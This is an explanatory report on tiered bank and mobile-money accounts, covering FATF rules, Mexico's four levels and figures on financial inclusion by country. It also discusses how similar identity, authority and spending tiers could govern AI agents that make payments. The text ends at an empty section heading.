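# Graduated Identity and Permission Tiers for AI Agents, Modeled on Tiered Bank Accounts

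## What are tiered accounts, and what would tiers for AI agents be?

A tiered account is a bank or mobile-money account whose limits depend on how much proof of identity its holder has supplied. A person with few documents can open one with low limits on payments and balances, then raise them later by supplying more proof. Many countries allow such accounts, mainly to reach people who would fail full document checks. AI agents, which are AI systems that take steps toward a goal by using tools or services, have begun to make payments. Similar tiers could limit which agents may transact and how much.

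A woman who sells vegetables at a market might have a national identity card and a phone but no proof of address, because she rents a room and the electricity bill is in her landlord's name. The local bank will not open an account for her without that proof. A mobile-money provider records her card and phone number and opens a wallet that allows payments of up to, say, $200. She can now take money from customers and pay her wholesaler. To buy a $900 refrigerator through the wallet, she would first have to provide more documents.

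Suppose a small furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its hardware. The agent finds a good price on hinges from a supplier that has never dealt with the furniture maker, and sends an order for $180. The supplier has only a message from a piece of software and an offer of payment. It cannot tell whether the furniture maker exists, whether it sent this agent, whether anyone there agreed to buy hinges, or whether the agent has ordered ten times too many.

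In both cases a firm has to decide whether to accept a small payment from a party it knows little about. The trader has no account anywhere, but the furniture maker probably has one with a bank that checked its papers years ago. The supplier lacks a link between the furniture maker and the software placing the order.

### Why firms check their customers

Banks and mobile-money providers ask for documents largely because the law requires them to help stop two crimes. The definitions in the Egmont Group's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* distinguish them by what the criminal wants to hide. (The Egmont Group is an association of national financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive reports of suspicious payments.) Money laundering disguises where money came from. A drug seller's cash, for example, has to look like a shop's income before the seller can spend it safely. Terrorist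 financing pays for terrorist activity, and the money may come from a legal source, such as wages. The sender conceals where the money is going and why.

A low limit hinders money launderers, who usually have a lot of money to move, but a payment that supports an attack can be small enough to fit under it.

A verified name on an account gives investigators somewhere to start in either case. It also lets a firm refuse people it must not serve and judge whether a customer's payments fit their line of work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, recommends how countries should require such checks, and national regulators turn its recommendations into rules.

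The burden of identity checks falls on people who lack documents. Nearly 80 percent of adults worldwide have a financial account, up from 50 percent in 2011, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). Of the 1.3 billion adults without one, about 900 million already own a mobile phone.

Missing documents are a common reason for the gap, though not the main one. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that 59 percent of adults without accounts in Sub-Saharan Africa said they did not have enough money to use mobile money. Missing documentation was the second most common reason, ahead of distance from a mobile-money outlet, which 28 percent named. Depending on the country, applicants may need a personal ID and proof of address, such as a utility bill in their own name.

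To open a mobile-money account in the region, a person typically needs a SIM card registered in their name, and registering the SIM requires an ID, so people without an ID typically can't open an account. Only about a quarter of the region's adults without accounts have the ID, the phone and the registered SIM. About 800 million people have no ID at all, down from 1 billion in 2017, according to World Bank figures presented by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. About 41 percent of adults without ID in developing countries say they cannot buy a SIM card, according to a World Bank text on the site of eTrade for all.

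Most of these people are probably harmless. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, has said that most excluded people are not higher risk, and that cost or a lack of formal documents keeps them out. This is an official's judgement without a measured crime rate to support it, but it is plausible because people's reasons for having no utility bill, such as renting, living with relatives or fleeing a war, have little to do with laundering money. She also argues that exclusion helps criminals by enlarging the informal cash economy, where they can hide.

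### Due diligence, tiers and caps

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the set of checks a financial firm uses to identify a customer, verify that identity, understand what the account is for and monitor how the customer uses it. People in the industry often use "know your customer" (KYC) to mean much the same thing. The firm identifies the customer once, but its monitoring continues out of the customer's sight for as long as the account is open.

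Simplified due diligence (SDD) is a lighter form of those checks, allowed when the assessed risk is lower. A provider might accept one document instead of the usual two, or delay verifying an address. Enhanced due diligence is the heavier form for higher-risk customers, and can include questions about where their money came from and closer scrutiny of their payments. International standards let countries vary the checks by risk.

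A tier pairs identity requirements with limits and a list of permitted functions. A bottom-tier wallet, for example, might allow local transfers but no payments abroad. Jerving (2019), in *How aid organizations navigate rigid ID requirements for customers*, quoted Robin Newnham of the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial regulators, as saying that a provider will not require a passport or proof of address for a basic phone account with a transaction limit of a couple of hundred dollars. In Somalia, which at the time issued no national ID cards, the tiered system let community leaders vouch for people. But a World Food Programme staff member told Jerving that some of the people the programme serves could not meet even the light requirements.

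A cap is a fixed limit on a single payment, on a balance, or on a total over a period. If the trader's wallet had a cap of $200 per payment but no cap on the monthly total, someone else could use the same kind of wallet to move $6,000 in thirty payments. Splitting a large sum to stay under a limit is called structuring, and it is why designers of tiers usually combine several caps.

An escalation trigger is an event that requires more identity evidence, a human's approval, a hold on the money or a move to a lower tier. For example, if the trader's takings approach her monthly limit, the provider asks for another document. If forty strangers send money to her wallet in one afternoon and someone withdraws all of it within the hour, the provider should probably freeze the wallet and ask questions.

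Accounts with low limits can still involve close checks. According to FATF, Singapore's central bank works with retail banks to offer Limited Purpose Banking Accounts to people who pose a higher risk, such as those with past convictions for serious financial crime. The accounts cover basic banking needs, and the banks monitor them more closely than usual. A restricted account can therefore suit someone with complete identity documents but a bad record, as well as someone who lacks documents. An agent that nobody has dealt with before could resemble either person.

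### Agents and the people behind them

AI agents require separate terms for parties that are usually one person at a bank counter. The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, here the furniture maker. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The furniture maker might run its own agent, or it might subscribe to a software company's service, in which case the software company is the operator.

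A credential is a signed digital statement about an agent, its principal or its authority. The signature lets another party, such as the supplier, check who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. A mandate is a record of what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including its limits and expiry. For example, a mandate might let the agent buy hinges and screws, spending no more than $250 per order and $1,000 per month, and expire on 31 March.

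Payment firms have started using the term "know your agent" (KYA) for checks on who is behind an agent, what it may do and whether it stays within that authority. At a conference in September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese technology firm Ant Digital Technologies, framed KYA as three questions: who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it (reported in Gordon 2026, *Know your agent*). These are good questions, but a fourth is missing, and discussions of agent identity often fail to distinguish the four.

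*Who is acting?* A card with a photograph settles this for the trader, but for software it is less clear what "who" refers to. *AI Identity*, a 2026 survey of standards, locates an agent's identity in its configuration, listing the standing instructions it runs on, the tools it can use and the credentials others assigned to it. An operator can change any of these in a minute. One configuration can also run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so "the furniture maker's purchasing agent" may refer to one running program or many.

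*For whom?* Someone has to be answerable if the order goes wrong, and software cannot be sued or jailed. Under the governance model in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, the principal stays legally accountable, and a firm dealing with an agent should know which legal person is ultimately responsible for it. The model also adds a check on recourse, missing from Bian's list, that covers who can pause the agent, revoke its authority or dispute what it did.

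*With what authority?* An agent can be exactly what it appears to be, and belong to exactly the firm named in its credential, and still have no permission to buy hinges. *AI Identity* treats delegation as something that any kind of software identity can carry, and not as a separate kind of identity. One way to compute the authority comes from a design for controlling agents in critical infrastructure. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), each action carries the permissions of the human who delegated it, the limits of the agent's own role and the circumstances of the task, and the agent may do only what all of these allow:

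effective authority = human's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ task context

If the furniture maker's purchasing manager may spend $5,000 and the agent's role allows $500, the agent may spend up to $500. If its current task is to restock hinges, it may spend that money only on hinges. It can never do more than the manager is allowed to do.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended bounds and limits. The paper separates reliability from identity because a credential can establish who is acting and with what delegated authority without giving any evidence of how well the agent performs. In one of its examples, a bank runs an agent that handles payments that have hit a problem, and the vendor ships a new version of the underlying model. The agent still belongs to the same bank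 and has the same permissions, but the evidence that it behaves well came from the old model, so the bank suspends its claim of reliability until it has retested the agent.

When the trader pays her wholesaler, knowing who she is nearly answers all four questions. She acts for herself, she needs nobody's permission to spend her own money, and she bears the loss if she buys too many onions. This is why ordinary banking can rely so heavily on an identity card. A supplier that accepts an equivalent card from an agent knows which agent it is dealing with, but still doesn't know whom the agent acts for, what it is permitted to spend, or who bears the loss if it buys the wrong thing.

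### The argument for tiers

The case for letting poorly documented customers in at a low limit rests on three premises:

1. Small limits bound the harm that an unknown party can do.
2. Better evidence about that party justifies larger limits.
3. Monitoring catches what the first check missed, early enough to matter.

If these premises hold, a firm can give a stranger limited access at first and adjust it, rather than having to refuse them or trust them outright. The proposal for AI agents is that the premises also hold for them, or can be made to.

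A little arithmetic shows how much the premises lean on one another. Suppose a wallet has a cap of $200 per day and its provider takes five days to notice fraud. The most a fraudster can move through it is $1,000. In general the exposure is at most

*E* = *N* × *L* × *T*

where *N* is the number of wallets one person controls, *L* is the daily cap and *T* is the number of days before the provider steps in. The cap fixes only *L*. With a hundred wallets the same fraudster can move $100,000. An identity check at the bottom tier therefore has a job that is easy to overlook: it keeps *N* close to one, since most people have only one identity card. Monitoring keeps *T* short. It has to work before the money is gone, and Hsu and colleagues class the moving of funds as irreversible.

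The formula also counts only money that passes through the account. Losing that money is most of what can go wrong with the trader's wallet. But the purchasing agent could order the wrong hinges for $180 and hold up a week's production, and no cap on payments would limit that loss.

A designer of tiers for agents has to choose what the better evidence should be about, a choice that banks seldom face. Tiers could rest on identity, so that an agent's limit rises as its operator proves more about who runs it and who its principal is. They could rest on authority. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for running personal AI agents that has two levels of authority. The agent may use its internal tools, such as its memory, without asking, but it needs the user's consent each time it takes an action that reaches outside. Or tiers could rest on reliability. Hsu and colleagues propose three steps,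 in which a firm first asserts that its agent stays within bounds, then tests the assertion in its own environment, and finally has an independent assessor run the same tests. A payment firm could attach a higher cap to each step.

Tiers in finance mostly rest on identity. A second document makes a customer easier to find and makes it harder for them to open the same account again under another name. For a human holder, that is usually reason enough to raise the limit, even though the document does little to show that the customer is honest. The trader could move up from the $200 tier by providing a utility bill. A utility bill from the furniture maker would help the hinge supplier find someone to complain to after a bad order, but it wouldn't make a bad order less likely.

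## How do tiered account rules work?

Tiered accounts exist because the FATF Recommendations let a bank check some customers less thoroughly than others. FATF's influence comes from peer review, because it cannot fine banks or take away their licences. Assessors from other countries rate how well each country follows the Recommendations, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks tend to be more suspicious of customers from listed countries, so finance ministries care a lot about their country's ratings.

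Since 2012 the Recommendations have required a risk-based approach, in which countries and firms work out where money laundering and terrorist financing are most likely, put most of their effort there and do less elsewhere. A firm can therefore require fewer documents for a market trader's wallet than for an oil importer's company account. A regulator that adopts this approach accepts that some criminals will get through the lighter checks, because collecting electricity bills from every market trader would leave staff less time to examine the oil importer.

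### Lower risk and low risk

Inherent risk is the risk that a product or customer presents before anyone applies controls. Residual risk is what remains afterwards. A phone wallet has high inherent risk if anyone can open it without documents, it has no limits and it can send money to any country. If the provider caps payments at $200, blocks foreign transfers and allows one wallet per registered SIM card, the residual risk is much smaller.

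A bank can justify dropping identity checks on an account only if the account's other features, such as its caps, make it fairly safe. Identity checks are themselves a control, so counting them in the safety rating would make the argument circular. If a bank rates an account as safe because it inspects every holder's passport, it can't use that rating to justify dropping the inspection.

The Recommendations treat "lower" and "low" risk differently. Where the risk is *lower* than usual, a firm may simplify its checks but must still carry them out. Where the risk is *low* in absolute terms, a country may exempt a type of firm or activity from some of the requirements, though only in strictly limited and justified circumstances. For example, a basic savings account for pensioners might qualify for simplified checks, while a prepaid card that holds $30 and works only on city buses might qualify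 for an exemption, in which case its issuer might never learn who bought it.

### The 2025 change to the standards

In February 2025 FATF amended Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach. The amendment changed the wording for countries that identify lower risks from "may decide to allow" simplified measures to "should allow and encourage" them. FATF's assessors treat "should" as "must" when they rate a country. A government that makes every bank demand full documents from every customer used to comply with this part of the standard, but now risks a worse rating.

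The amendment also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations. FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates it. Requiring proof of address for a wallet with a $200 limit is probably excessive for the risk, so it fails the first condition. The $200 limit itself appears to meet that condition, but it does little to mitigate the risk if anyone can multiply it by opening fifty wallets.

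FATF now also requires supervisors to take a firm's mitigating measures into account, and says this is meant to prevent overcompliance. Banks ask for documents that simplified checks don't require because they worry that a supervisor will notice the missing documents and overlook the caps and monitoring that make up for them.

Another amendment concerns accounts that people open remotely. The standards used to list business conducted without a face-to-face meeting as an example of potentially higher risk. They now do so only where the firm has not taken appropriate measures to reduce the risk. Providers of phone wallets needed this change because many of their customers live far from a branch.

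None of this obliges a bank to accept a particular customer. Countries have to allow and encourage simplified checks, but firms only have to *consider* varying their measures according to risk. A bank that finds small accounts unprofitable can still ask for an electricity bill in the applicant's name. FATF can put pressure on governments, and it revised its assessment methodology in June 2025 to cover the new requirements, but that doesn't make low-margin customers more profitable for banks.

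### What simplified checks still have to cover

Recommendation 10 divides customer due diligence into four parts: identity, beneficial ownership, purpose and monitoring. The beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls the money. Under simplified due diligence, the firm must still cover all four parts but can do less work on each.

Identification and verification are separate steps, and a provider can do them at different times. The provider identifies the vegetable trader by taking her name and date of birth, and verifies her identity by checking those details against a reliable, independent source, such as her identity card or a government database. In lower-risk cases, the standards let the provider open the account first and verify the details later, for example once her payments pass a set amount. Until then, the provider relies on what she has stated, and a cap limits the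 damage if it is false.

To establish beneficial ownership, the provider can usually assume that a person who opens a small wallet owns the money in it, and ask her to confirm that she is acting for herself. This is probably the weakest of the simplified checks, because someone paid $20 to open a wallet for a stranger will also confirm it.

A provider can infer an account's purpose from the product. A wallet that allows only small domestic payments has a fairly obvious use, so the provider doesn't need to ask the trader how she plans to use hers. A company that wants to send $400,000 abroad every month would have to explain why.

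The standards also let a firm review lower-risk accounts less often, or monitor only payments above a reasonable amount. But if a provider verifies nothing at opening and also stops monitoring, it has no later point at which it would discover a false name. It is therefore sensible to combine light checks at opening with closer monitoring afterwards, at least until the provider has seen how the customer behaves.

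A new account has no history, so the provider compares its activity with that of similar customers. Market traders, for example, typically receive many small payments during the day and make a few larger ones to wholesalers. Software can flag a wallet that departs from this pattern, and staff can then call the customer, ask for a document or stop a transfer. If they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, the standards no longer permit simplified checks for that customer, however small the sums.

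### Designing an account

In June 2025 FATF published guidance on applying the amended standards to people whom banks had excluded or served badly. It sets out three steps: assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, and apply checks proportionate to the remaining risk. The order matters because a firm that starts with a list of documents and looks for the risk afterwards will tend to keep the whole list.

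A risk assessment covers the customers, the product, where the money can go, and how people open and use the account. It has to be more specific than a label such as "high-risk country." FATF describes how the Dutch Association of Banks defined low-, neutral- and high-risk scenarios, with practical cases for each, for customers connected to countries on the EU's high-risk list. A student who receives rent money from parents in a listed country can then be treated differently from a trading company that receives large payments from the same country.

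The firm then picks controls that address the risks it has found. Terrorist financing can involve sums small enough to fit under a low cap, so if that is the main worry, a firm may get more from blocking foreign transfers or screening customers' names against sanctions lists than from lowering the cap. A lower cap would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

The firm decides what to ask of the customer only after that. It can also seek evidence from another source. Asylum seekers in Sweden, for example, often lacked the documents that banks expected. According to FATF, the Swedish Bankers' Association and the Swedish Migration Agency designed an online process in which the agency confirms an applicant's identity to the bank. The bank still verifies who the customer is, but it relies on the agency's earlier examination of the applicant's identity.

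The World Bank has turned this reasoning into a design tool, a risk assessment module for financial inclusion products in the toolkit it offers countries for assessing their money laundering risk. The user enters a product's features, such as who may open the account, how much it can hold and whether it can send money abroad, and considers the crime risks around it. If the resulting risk is too high for simplified checks, the designer changes the features and runs the assessment again.

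Suppose a provider wants to offer a wallet for seasonal farm workers. Its first design is open to companies and individuals, has no balance limit and allows transfers to any country. This design is assessed as high risk, so the provider restricts the wallet to individuals, caps monthly deposits at about a month's farm wages and removes foreign transfers. If these changes lower the risk enough, the provider can accept the workers with simplified checks. But if many of the workers are migrants who want to send money home, the provider has removed the function they most need. It might do better to allow transfers to one or two countries, with a low cap, and ask for more evidence from the workers who use them.

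The module is useful because it ties the checks to the product, so a provider can respond to a bad rating by changing the product rather than turning people away. But the ratings depend on the judgements of whoever uses the module, and a designer who wants approval can keep adjusting the answers along with the features. The rating is also a forecast, so once people are using the wallet, the provider should compare it with the actual fraud and suspicious payments observed.

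### Mexico's four levels

Mexico has one of the most finely graded schedules. The central bank, Banco de México, sets the account levels and their limits. The finance ministry sets the identification rules under Article 115 of the banking law and has published them in compiled form (Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público, 2022). Banco de México's *Circular 14/2011* (2011) created four levels and fixed their limits. The central bank kept the four levels when it amended the later rules that now contain them (Banco de México, 2022). Banks began preparing a fifth category, Level 2 Bis, in 2026.

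The limits are set in UDIs, units of account whose peso value follows inflation. The peso figures below use about 8.33 pesos per UDI, the rate implied by a conversion in the newspaper El Cronista.

| Level | Identity evidence | Limit on deposits per calendar month | Permitted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the bank keeps no identity file | 750 UDIs (about 6,200 pesos), with a maximum balance of 1,000 UDIs (about 8,300 pesos) | Individuals only; debit card, no access by mobile phone |
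| 2 | Basic personal details, which the bank can check remotely | 3,000 UDIs (about 25,000 pesos) | Card payments, transfers and mobile access |
| 2 Bis | Simplified checks; no tax number needed | 15,000 UDIs (about 125,000 pesos), including at most 3,000 UDIs in cash | Receiving payments as a small business |
| 3 | Fuller personal details, with an identity check in person or by video call | 10,000 UDIs (about 83,000 pesos) | As Level 2; companies may also hold one |
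| 4 | Full customer file with supporting documents | None | All ordinary services, including cheques |

Level 1 is closer to an exemption than to simplified due diligence, because the bank doesn't know whose account it is. The Level 3 limit applies per customer, so someone with two accounts at a bank cannot double it. A bank can't apply such a limit to people it hasn't identified, and a determined person could acquire several Level 1 cards. The rules therefore restrict each card tightly, capping its balance as well as its deposits and not allowing access by phone.

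Apart from the balance cap at Level 1, all these limits apply to money coming in, which according to El Cronista includes transfers, cheques and cash. A trader with a Level 2 account can save for several months and then buy a refrigerator in one payment, which a wallet capped at $200 per payment would not allow. But someone who steals her card and PIN may also be able to take several months of savings, whereas a cap on outgoing payments would slow them down. Mexico's limits hinder people who want to move large sums through an account, but the bank needs other controls to protect the money already there.

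Because the limit applies to each calendar month, a customer can deposit the full 3,000 UDIs on 31 January and another 3,000 on 1 February. A limit over any thirty consecutive days would prevent this, but customers would find it harder to work out how much more they could deposit.

The limits are set in UDIs, a unit linked to inflation, so the regulator does not have to revise them as prices rise. One El Cronista article put the Level 3 limit of 10,000 UDIs at 80,405 pesos, and another put the same limit at about 83,298.

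Level 2 Bis departs from the older pattern, in which higher limits always required more identification. It lets small shops receive more each month than a Level 3 account does, with less proof of identity. The Mexican banks' association, ABM (2026), announced the 15,000-UDI limit in June 2026, and El Imparcial's *Podrás crear una nueva cuenta sin RFC con esta opción* (2026) reported that applicants would not need an RFC, the Mexican tax number. Cash deposits are limited to 3,000 UDIs, the same amount that a Level 2 account can receive in total, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mexico's Central Bank Introduces Simplified Account Rules to Accelerate Digital Payments Adoption*, which calls the account Level 3 Bis. Everything above that has to arrive electronically, so the sender's bank or wallet provider has a record of it. Investigators can trace those payments, which helps explain why the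 regulator allows more of them.

Banks have eighteen months to adapt their systems to the new rules. By October the N2 Bis account had a new name, "Cuenta fácil" ("easy account"), according to El Economista's *"Cuenta fácil", nuevo nombre de la N2 Bis* (2026).

### Other ways to divide the levels

Senegal has simpler rules for electronic money, set by the Central Bank of West African States, which serves eight countries that share a currency. Under the central bank's 2015 instruction, a customer the provider has not identified can hold up to 200,000 CFA francs (about €300) and load up to the same amount each month. An identified customer can hold up to 2 million francs and load up to 10 million a month.

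Two levels are easy to explain to a customer and to an agent at a kiosk, but the gap between them is large. A customer who needs to receive 250,000 francs a month has to meet the requirements for receiving 10 million, though this may take little time if she already has an identity card. Mexico's extra levels are useful mainly where customers might be able to supply basic details but not a full set of documents.

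Nigeria introduced three tiers of bank account in January 2013. At the first tier, a customer gave a photograph and basic details, with no proof required, and could deposit up to 20,000 naira at a time and hold up to 200,000. At the second, the bank checked the details against official databases, and the limits rose to 50,000 per deposit and 400,000 for the balance. The third required full documents and had no balance limit. Limits on single deposits and balances do not by themselves cap how much money moves through an account. Someone who deposits 20,000 naira every morning and withdraws it every evening moves 600,000 in a month and never has more than 20,000 in the account. The central bank set separate daily limits for payments by mobile phone, which partly address this.

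Nigeria also set its limits in naira. A balance of 200,000 naira was worth roughly $1,300 in early 2013, but would have been worth about $130 at late-2024 exchange rates. The central bank has since raised the limits and now requires an identity number even at the bottom tier.

In Indonesia, a step-up can depend on an event rather than an amount. A customer can begin with light checks, and the bank asks for more when the customer comes to collect a debit card. The customer already has a reason to come in, and the bank can compare their face with a document without a separate appointment. The card also makes the account more useful to thieves and launderers as well as to its owner, which is a good reason to check more carefully at that point. Customers who never collect a card never reach the stronger check, so the bank still needs caps or monitoring for them.

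### From opening to upgrade

Suppose the vegetable trader lives in Mexico and opens a Level 2 account on her phone. She enters her name, date of birth, sex, state of birth and address, and the bank compares them with official records. She does not have to show the electricity bill, which is in her landlord's name. The account can receive about 25,000 pesos a month.

In an ordinary month she receives 19,000 pesos, mostly in small transfers, and pays most of it to her wholesaler. The bank's software builds a rough profile of her usual transactions. In December people buy more food, and by the 20th she has received 24,100 pesos. A restaurant then tries to send her 1,500 for a large order. That would bring her total for the month to 25,600, which is more than her account level allows, so the bank returns the money to the restaurant and sends her a message explaining why.

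She has done nothing wrong, and she can still spend the money in her account. Her allowance resets on 1 January, but she doesn't want to turn away restaurants for the eleven days until then, so she asks for an upgrade to Level 3. A bank employee calls her by video, compares her face with the photograph on her identity card and takes the remaining details. The restaurant sends the money again, and the payment goes through.

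Her limit is now about 83,000 pesos. The bank also has to revise the activity it expects in her account, since receipts of 40,000 pesos in a month were impossible before and may now be normal. If she could not complete the call, perhaps because her card had expired, she would stay at Level 2 with the old limit. Once her bank offers Level 2 Bis, she might choose that instead, since most of her customers pay by transfer and she would be unlikely to reach its cash limit.

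Now suppose that on 5 December the account receives 20,000 pesos from strangers within an hour, and someone tries to send all of it to a new recipient. Although the amount is well under the monthly limit, the bank should stop the payment and find out what is happening instead of offering an upgrade. A video call might confirm that the account belongs to the trader, but it would not show whether she sold her login details, whether a thief has her phone or whether she knows where the money came from.

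Her good record does not raise her limit, though months of ordinary trading help the bank recognise an unusual payment. Mexico's levels depend on what the customer supplies when opening or upgrading the account, so a person who completed the video call on the first day could have had the Level 3 limit at once.

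## Did tiered accounts bring people into formal finance?

Millions of people opened accounts under tiered rules, and many of them probably could not have passed full document checks. It is much harder to say how many would otherwise have had no account, because mobile phones were spreading at the same time and most countries that introduced tiers were also paying benefits into accounts or issuing digital identity numbers.

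The figures vary in how strong they are as evidence. A count is the number of accounts banks opened. A before-and-after comparison sets the share of adults with an account in one year against the share in a later year, so it includes the effects of everything that changed in between. A causal estimate compares people who could use lighter checks with similar people who could not. There appears to be no causal estimate of the tier rules alone for Mexico, Peru, India or Senegal.

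### The country figures

Mexican banks opened 9.1 million accounts in the two years after the four levels began, according to *Mexico’s Tiered KYC* by CGAP, a financial inclusion research body. Half of the accounts were at Level 1, which requires no identity evidence, 23 percent were at Level 2 and 4 percent were at Level 3. The remaining 23 percent may be ordinary Level 4 accounts. CGAP also counts 2.9 million prepaid cards that banks already ran for government programmes and then converted into Level 1 accounts. The conversion put those cards under the deposit rules, but the people holding them already had a card.

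The new Level 1 accounts were mostly for government payments too. Atlanta Fed (2024) calls the tiered approach a success for families receiving income support, but those families opened accounts to receive the benefit. Level 2 accounts are better evidence of ordinary demand, because most of the roughly 2.1 million came from two products people had to seek out. One was a card account that BBVA Bancomer offered through convenience stores. The other was a mobile account from Banamex and the phone company Telcel that customers could open on their phones.

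In Mexico, a later national survey, INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Inclusión Financiera (ENIF)* (2025), found that the share of people with some financial product rose by 8.7 percentage points between 2021 and 2024. The share with an account opened online or through a non-bank app rose by 7.6 points. Level 2 accounts can be opened remotely, so the tiers may have helped. But the tiers were already ten years old in 2021, and the 8.7-point rise includes credit, insurance and pensions as well as accounts.

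*Balancing KYC Regulation and COVID-19 Relief in Emerging Markets* (Kazzaz, 2020) reports that account ownership in Peru rose from 29 to 43 percent in the three years after the country launched its basic account. That is a large rise, but without the earlier trend we can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway. Customers can open an account with BiM, a Peruvian mobile wallet, within a couple of minutes by entering a few details and a national ID number. This saves a trip to a branch, but only for people who have an ID.

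India's figures are the largest and perhaps the easiest to misread. Its basic accounts, called Jan Dhan accounts, are part of a government programme to give every household a bank account. Kazzaz reports 380 million of them by 2019, up 300 percent since 2015. Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office, gives 147.2 million for 2015, which would make the growth closer to 160 percent. The two sources may start from different months of 2015. By 19 August 2026 the total had reached 590.9 million.

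Those totals cover the whole programme, most of which does not test opening accounts without ID. Kazzaz describes a lower tier within it, the "Small Account," which a customer can open without a national ID number. The totals could be just as high even if very few people had used that tier.

New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, reports that 35 percent of adults had bank accounts in 2011, and more than 89 percent had them in the World Bank's 2025 survey. In that period, India also enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and began paying many benefits directly into accounts. Any of these changes could explain much of the rise.

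FATF's June 2025 guidance includes figures from one electronic money provider in Senegal. In September 2024, 44.8 percent of the provider's wallets were at the lower level and 55.1 percent at the higher. Of the active users at the lower level, 52 percent had no government ID. This is only a count, and the provider's customers may not be typical of the country. It is still more informative about tiers than India's 590 million accounts, because it singles out people whom an ID requirement would have kept out.

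### Tiers, transfers, digital identity and phones

To isolate the effect of the tier rules, a study would need some people to get the lighter checks earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their demand for accounts. For example, if a central bank introduced a no-document tier in half the country's provinces a year before the rest, researchers could compare the two halves. Central banks usually change the rules for the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

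The closest work on India is *Banking the Unbanked* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2018), which exama bank records for 255 million new accounts. It compares regions where few people had prior access to banking, and which therefore had more to gain from the programme, with regions that banks already served well. Lending rose in the regions with little prior access, and so did defaults on new loans. This comes close to a causal estimate of the programme as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the identity rules from that of the government's push to open accounts, and its main outcome is credit.

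In Chile, families who already received conditional cash transfers could choose to get the money in a bank account instead of in cash, and researchers followed them for 33 months. The offer raised bank balances by about 0.7 percent of annual income, but this effect lasted no more than a year. Families also used their accounts for more transactions. Since they would have received the transfer either way, these effects came from the offer of an account. The effects were modest, which suggests that some of the activity in Mexico's Level 1 accounts came from the benefit payments rather than from the accounts.

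Digital identity is harder to separate from tiers because it can replace them. An electronic check against a government database often takes seconds, and Center for Global Development researchers judged this approach more promising in the long run than tiered checks. If a full check costs almost nothing, a bank has less reason to offer an account with a partial check and a low cap. But an electronic check works only if the customer is in the database. A lower tier was immediately useful to the Senegalese users without a government ID because they had no record for an electronic check to match.

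Kazzaz notes that providers in Pakistan, Ghana and Sri Lanka could open wallets using the identity checks phone companies had already done when registering SIM cards. A rise in wallets there reflects the tier rules, the SIM registration rules and the price of handsets, and a national total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Opening an account and using it

Many of the new accounts are idle. Indian banks treat an account as inoperative if the customer has made no transaction for more than two years. At public-sector banks, 39.62 percent of Jan Dhan accounts were inoperative in March 2017 and 20.91 percent in November 2024, according to Editorji's *Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana* (2024). The share then rose to 26 percent at the end of September 2025, or 142.8 million of 554.5 million accounts, according to The Wire (2025). Outlook India's *Around 26% Of PMJDY Accounts Inoperative,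 Government Tells Parliament* gives the same percentage for the programme as a whole. In August 2026, about one in four accounts was still inoperative and 57.2 million had a zero balance, according to a government reply to an activist's information request, reported by Deccan Chronicle (2026).

This measure favours the programme, since a person who withdraws 500 rupees once every twenty months counts as a user. It also depends on how fast banks open accounts. A new account can't become inoperative for two years, so a wave of openings lowers the percentage of inoperative accounts at first and may raise it later, even if customers' behaviour doesn't change. This effect could explain part of the improvement up to 2024.

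An account that is rarely used may still be useful to its owner. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 77 percent of the accounts in their 2018 data held some money. People rarely used the accounts at first, but gradually came to use them about as much as similar households that already had accounts. A later version of the study, by Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2022), covered 280 million accounts and found that people used them more in regions where theft had been common before the programme. A family that keeps its savings in the bank to protect them from theft may be well served even if it makes very few transactions.

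The State Bank of Pakistan publishes current figures by account level. Its *Branchless Banking (BB) Statistics (Apr-Jun 2026)* (2026) reports 159.4 million branchless accounts, which customers use through phones and local shops. Of these, 74.7 million, or 47 percent, were active. Customers made about 2.67 billion wallet transactions in the quarter, or roughly twelve a month for each active account.

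Senegal's figures on use are ambiguous. FATF's guidance gives activity figures of 68 percent and 32 percent for the provider's two levels. These could be the percentage of wallets in use at each level. But they add up to exactly 100, which two separate rates would do only by coincidence, so they may instead be each level's share of all active users. If so, they don't show how many wallets were dormant. This ambiguity makes them unsuitable for comparison with Pakistan's 47 percent.

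CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* argues that restrictive tiers may widen access but limit the service so much that people have little reason to use it, and that regulators may need to reconsider such tiers. FATF's new definition of financial inclusion supports this criticism because it requires active use as well as access, so a government can no longer demonstrate inclusion by the number of accounts alone.

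It is less certain that caps cause the low use. The average branchless account in Pakistan held 2,213 rupees, roughly $8, and a balance limit is unlikely to be why someone leaves so small a sum idle. Lack of income, or of shops that accept the wallet, seems a likelier reason. Pakistan's official inclusion index for 2024 is consistent with this, with scores of 72.3 for access, 62.5 for usage and 43.9 for quality, as reported in The News' *Pakistan’s financial inclusion level stands at 58.1 in 2024* (2026). But the index covers all financial services, so the low quality score can't be attributed to tiers.

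CGAP's objection is more convincing for people who trade through their accounts, such as the vegetable trader, who can reach a monthly deposit limit while owning very little. Mexico's central bank appears to have accepted a similar argument. Mexico Now's *Bank of Mexico* reports that the bank proposed the account now called Level 2 Bis to match how people use accounts today. The rules the bank issued in June 2026 also raised transaction limits, according to Crowdfund Insider. The lack of a function people need, such as transfers abroad for migrant workers, can do as much harm as a low limit.

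### Why firms ask for more than the rules require

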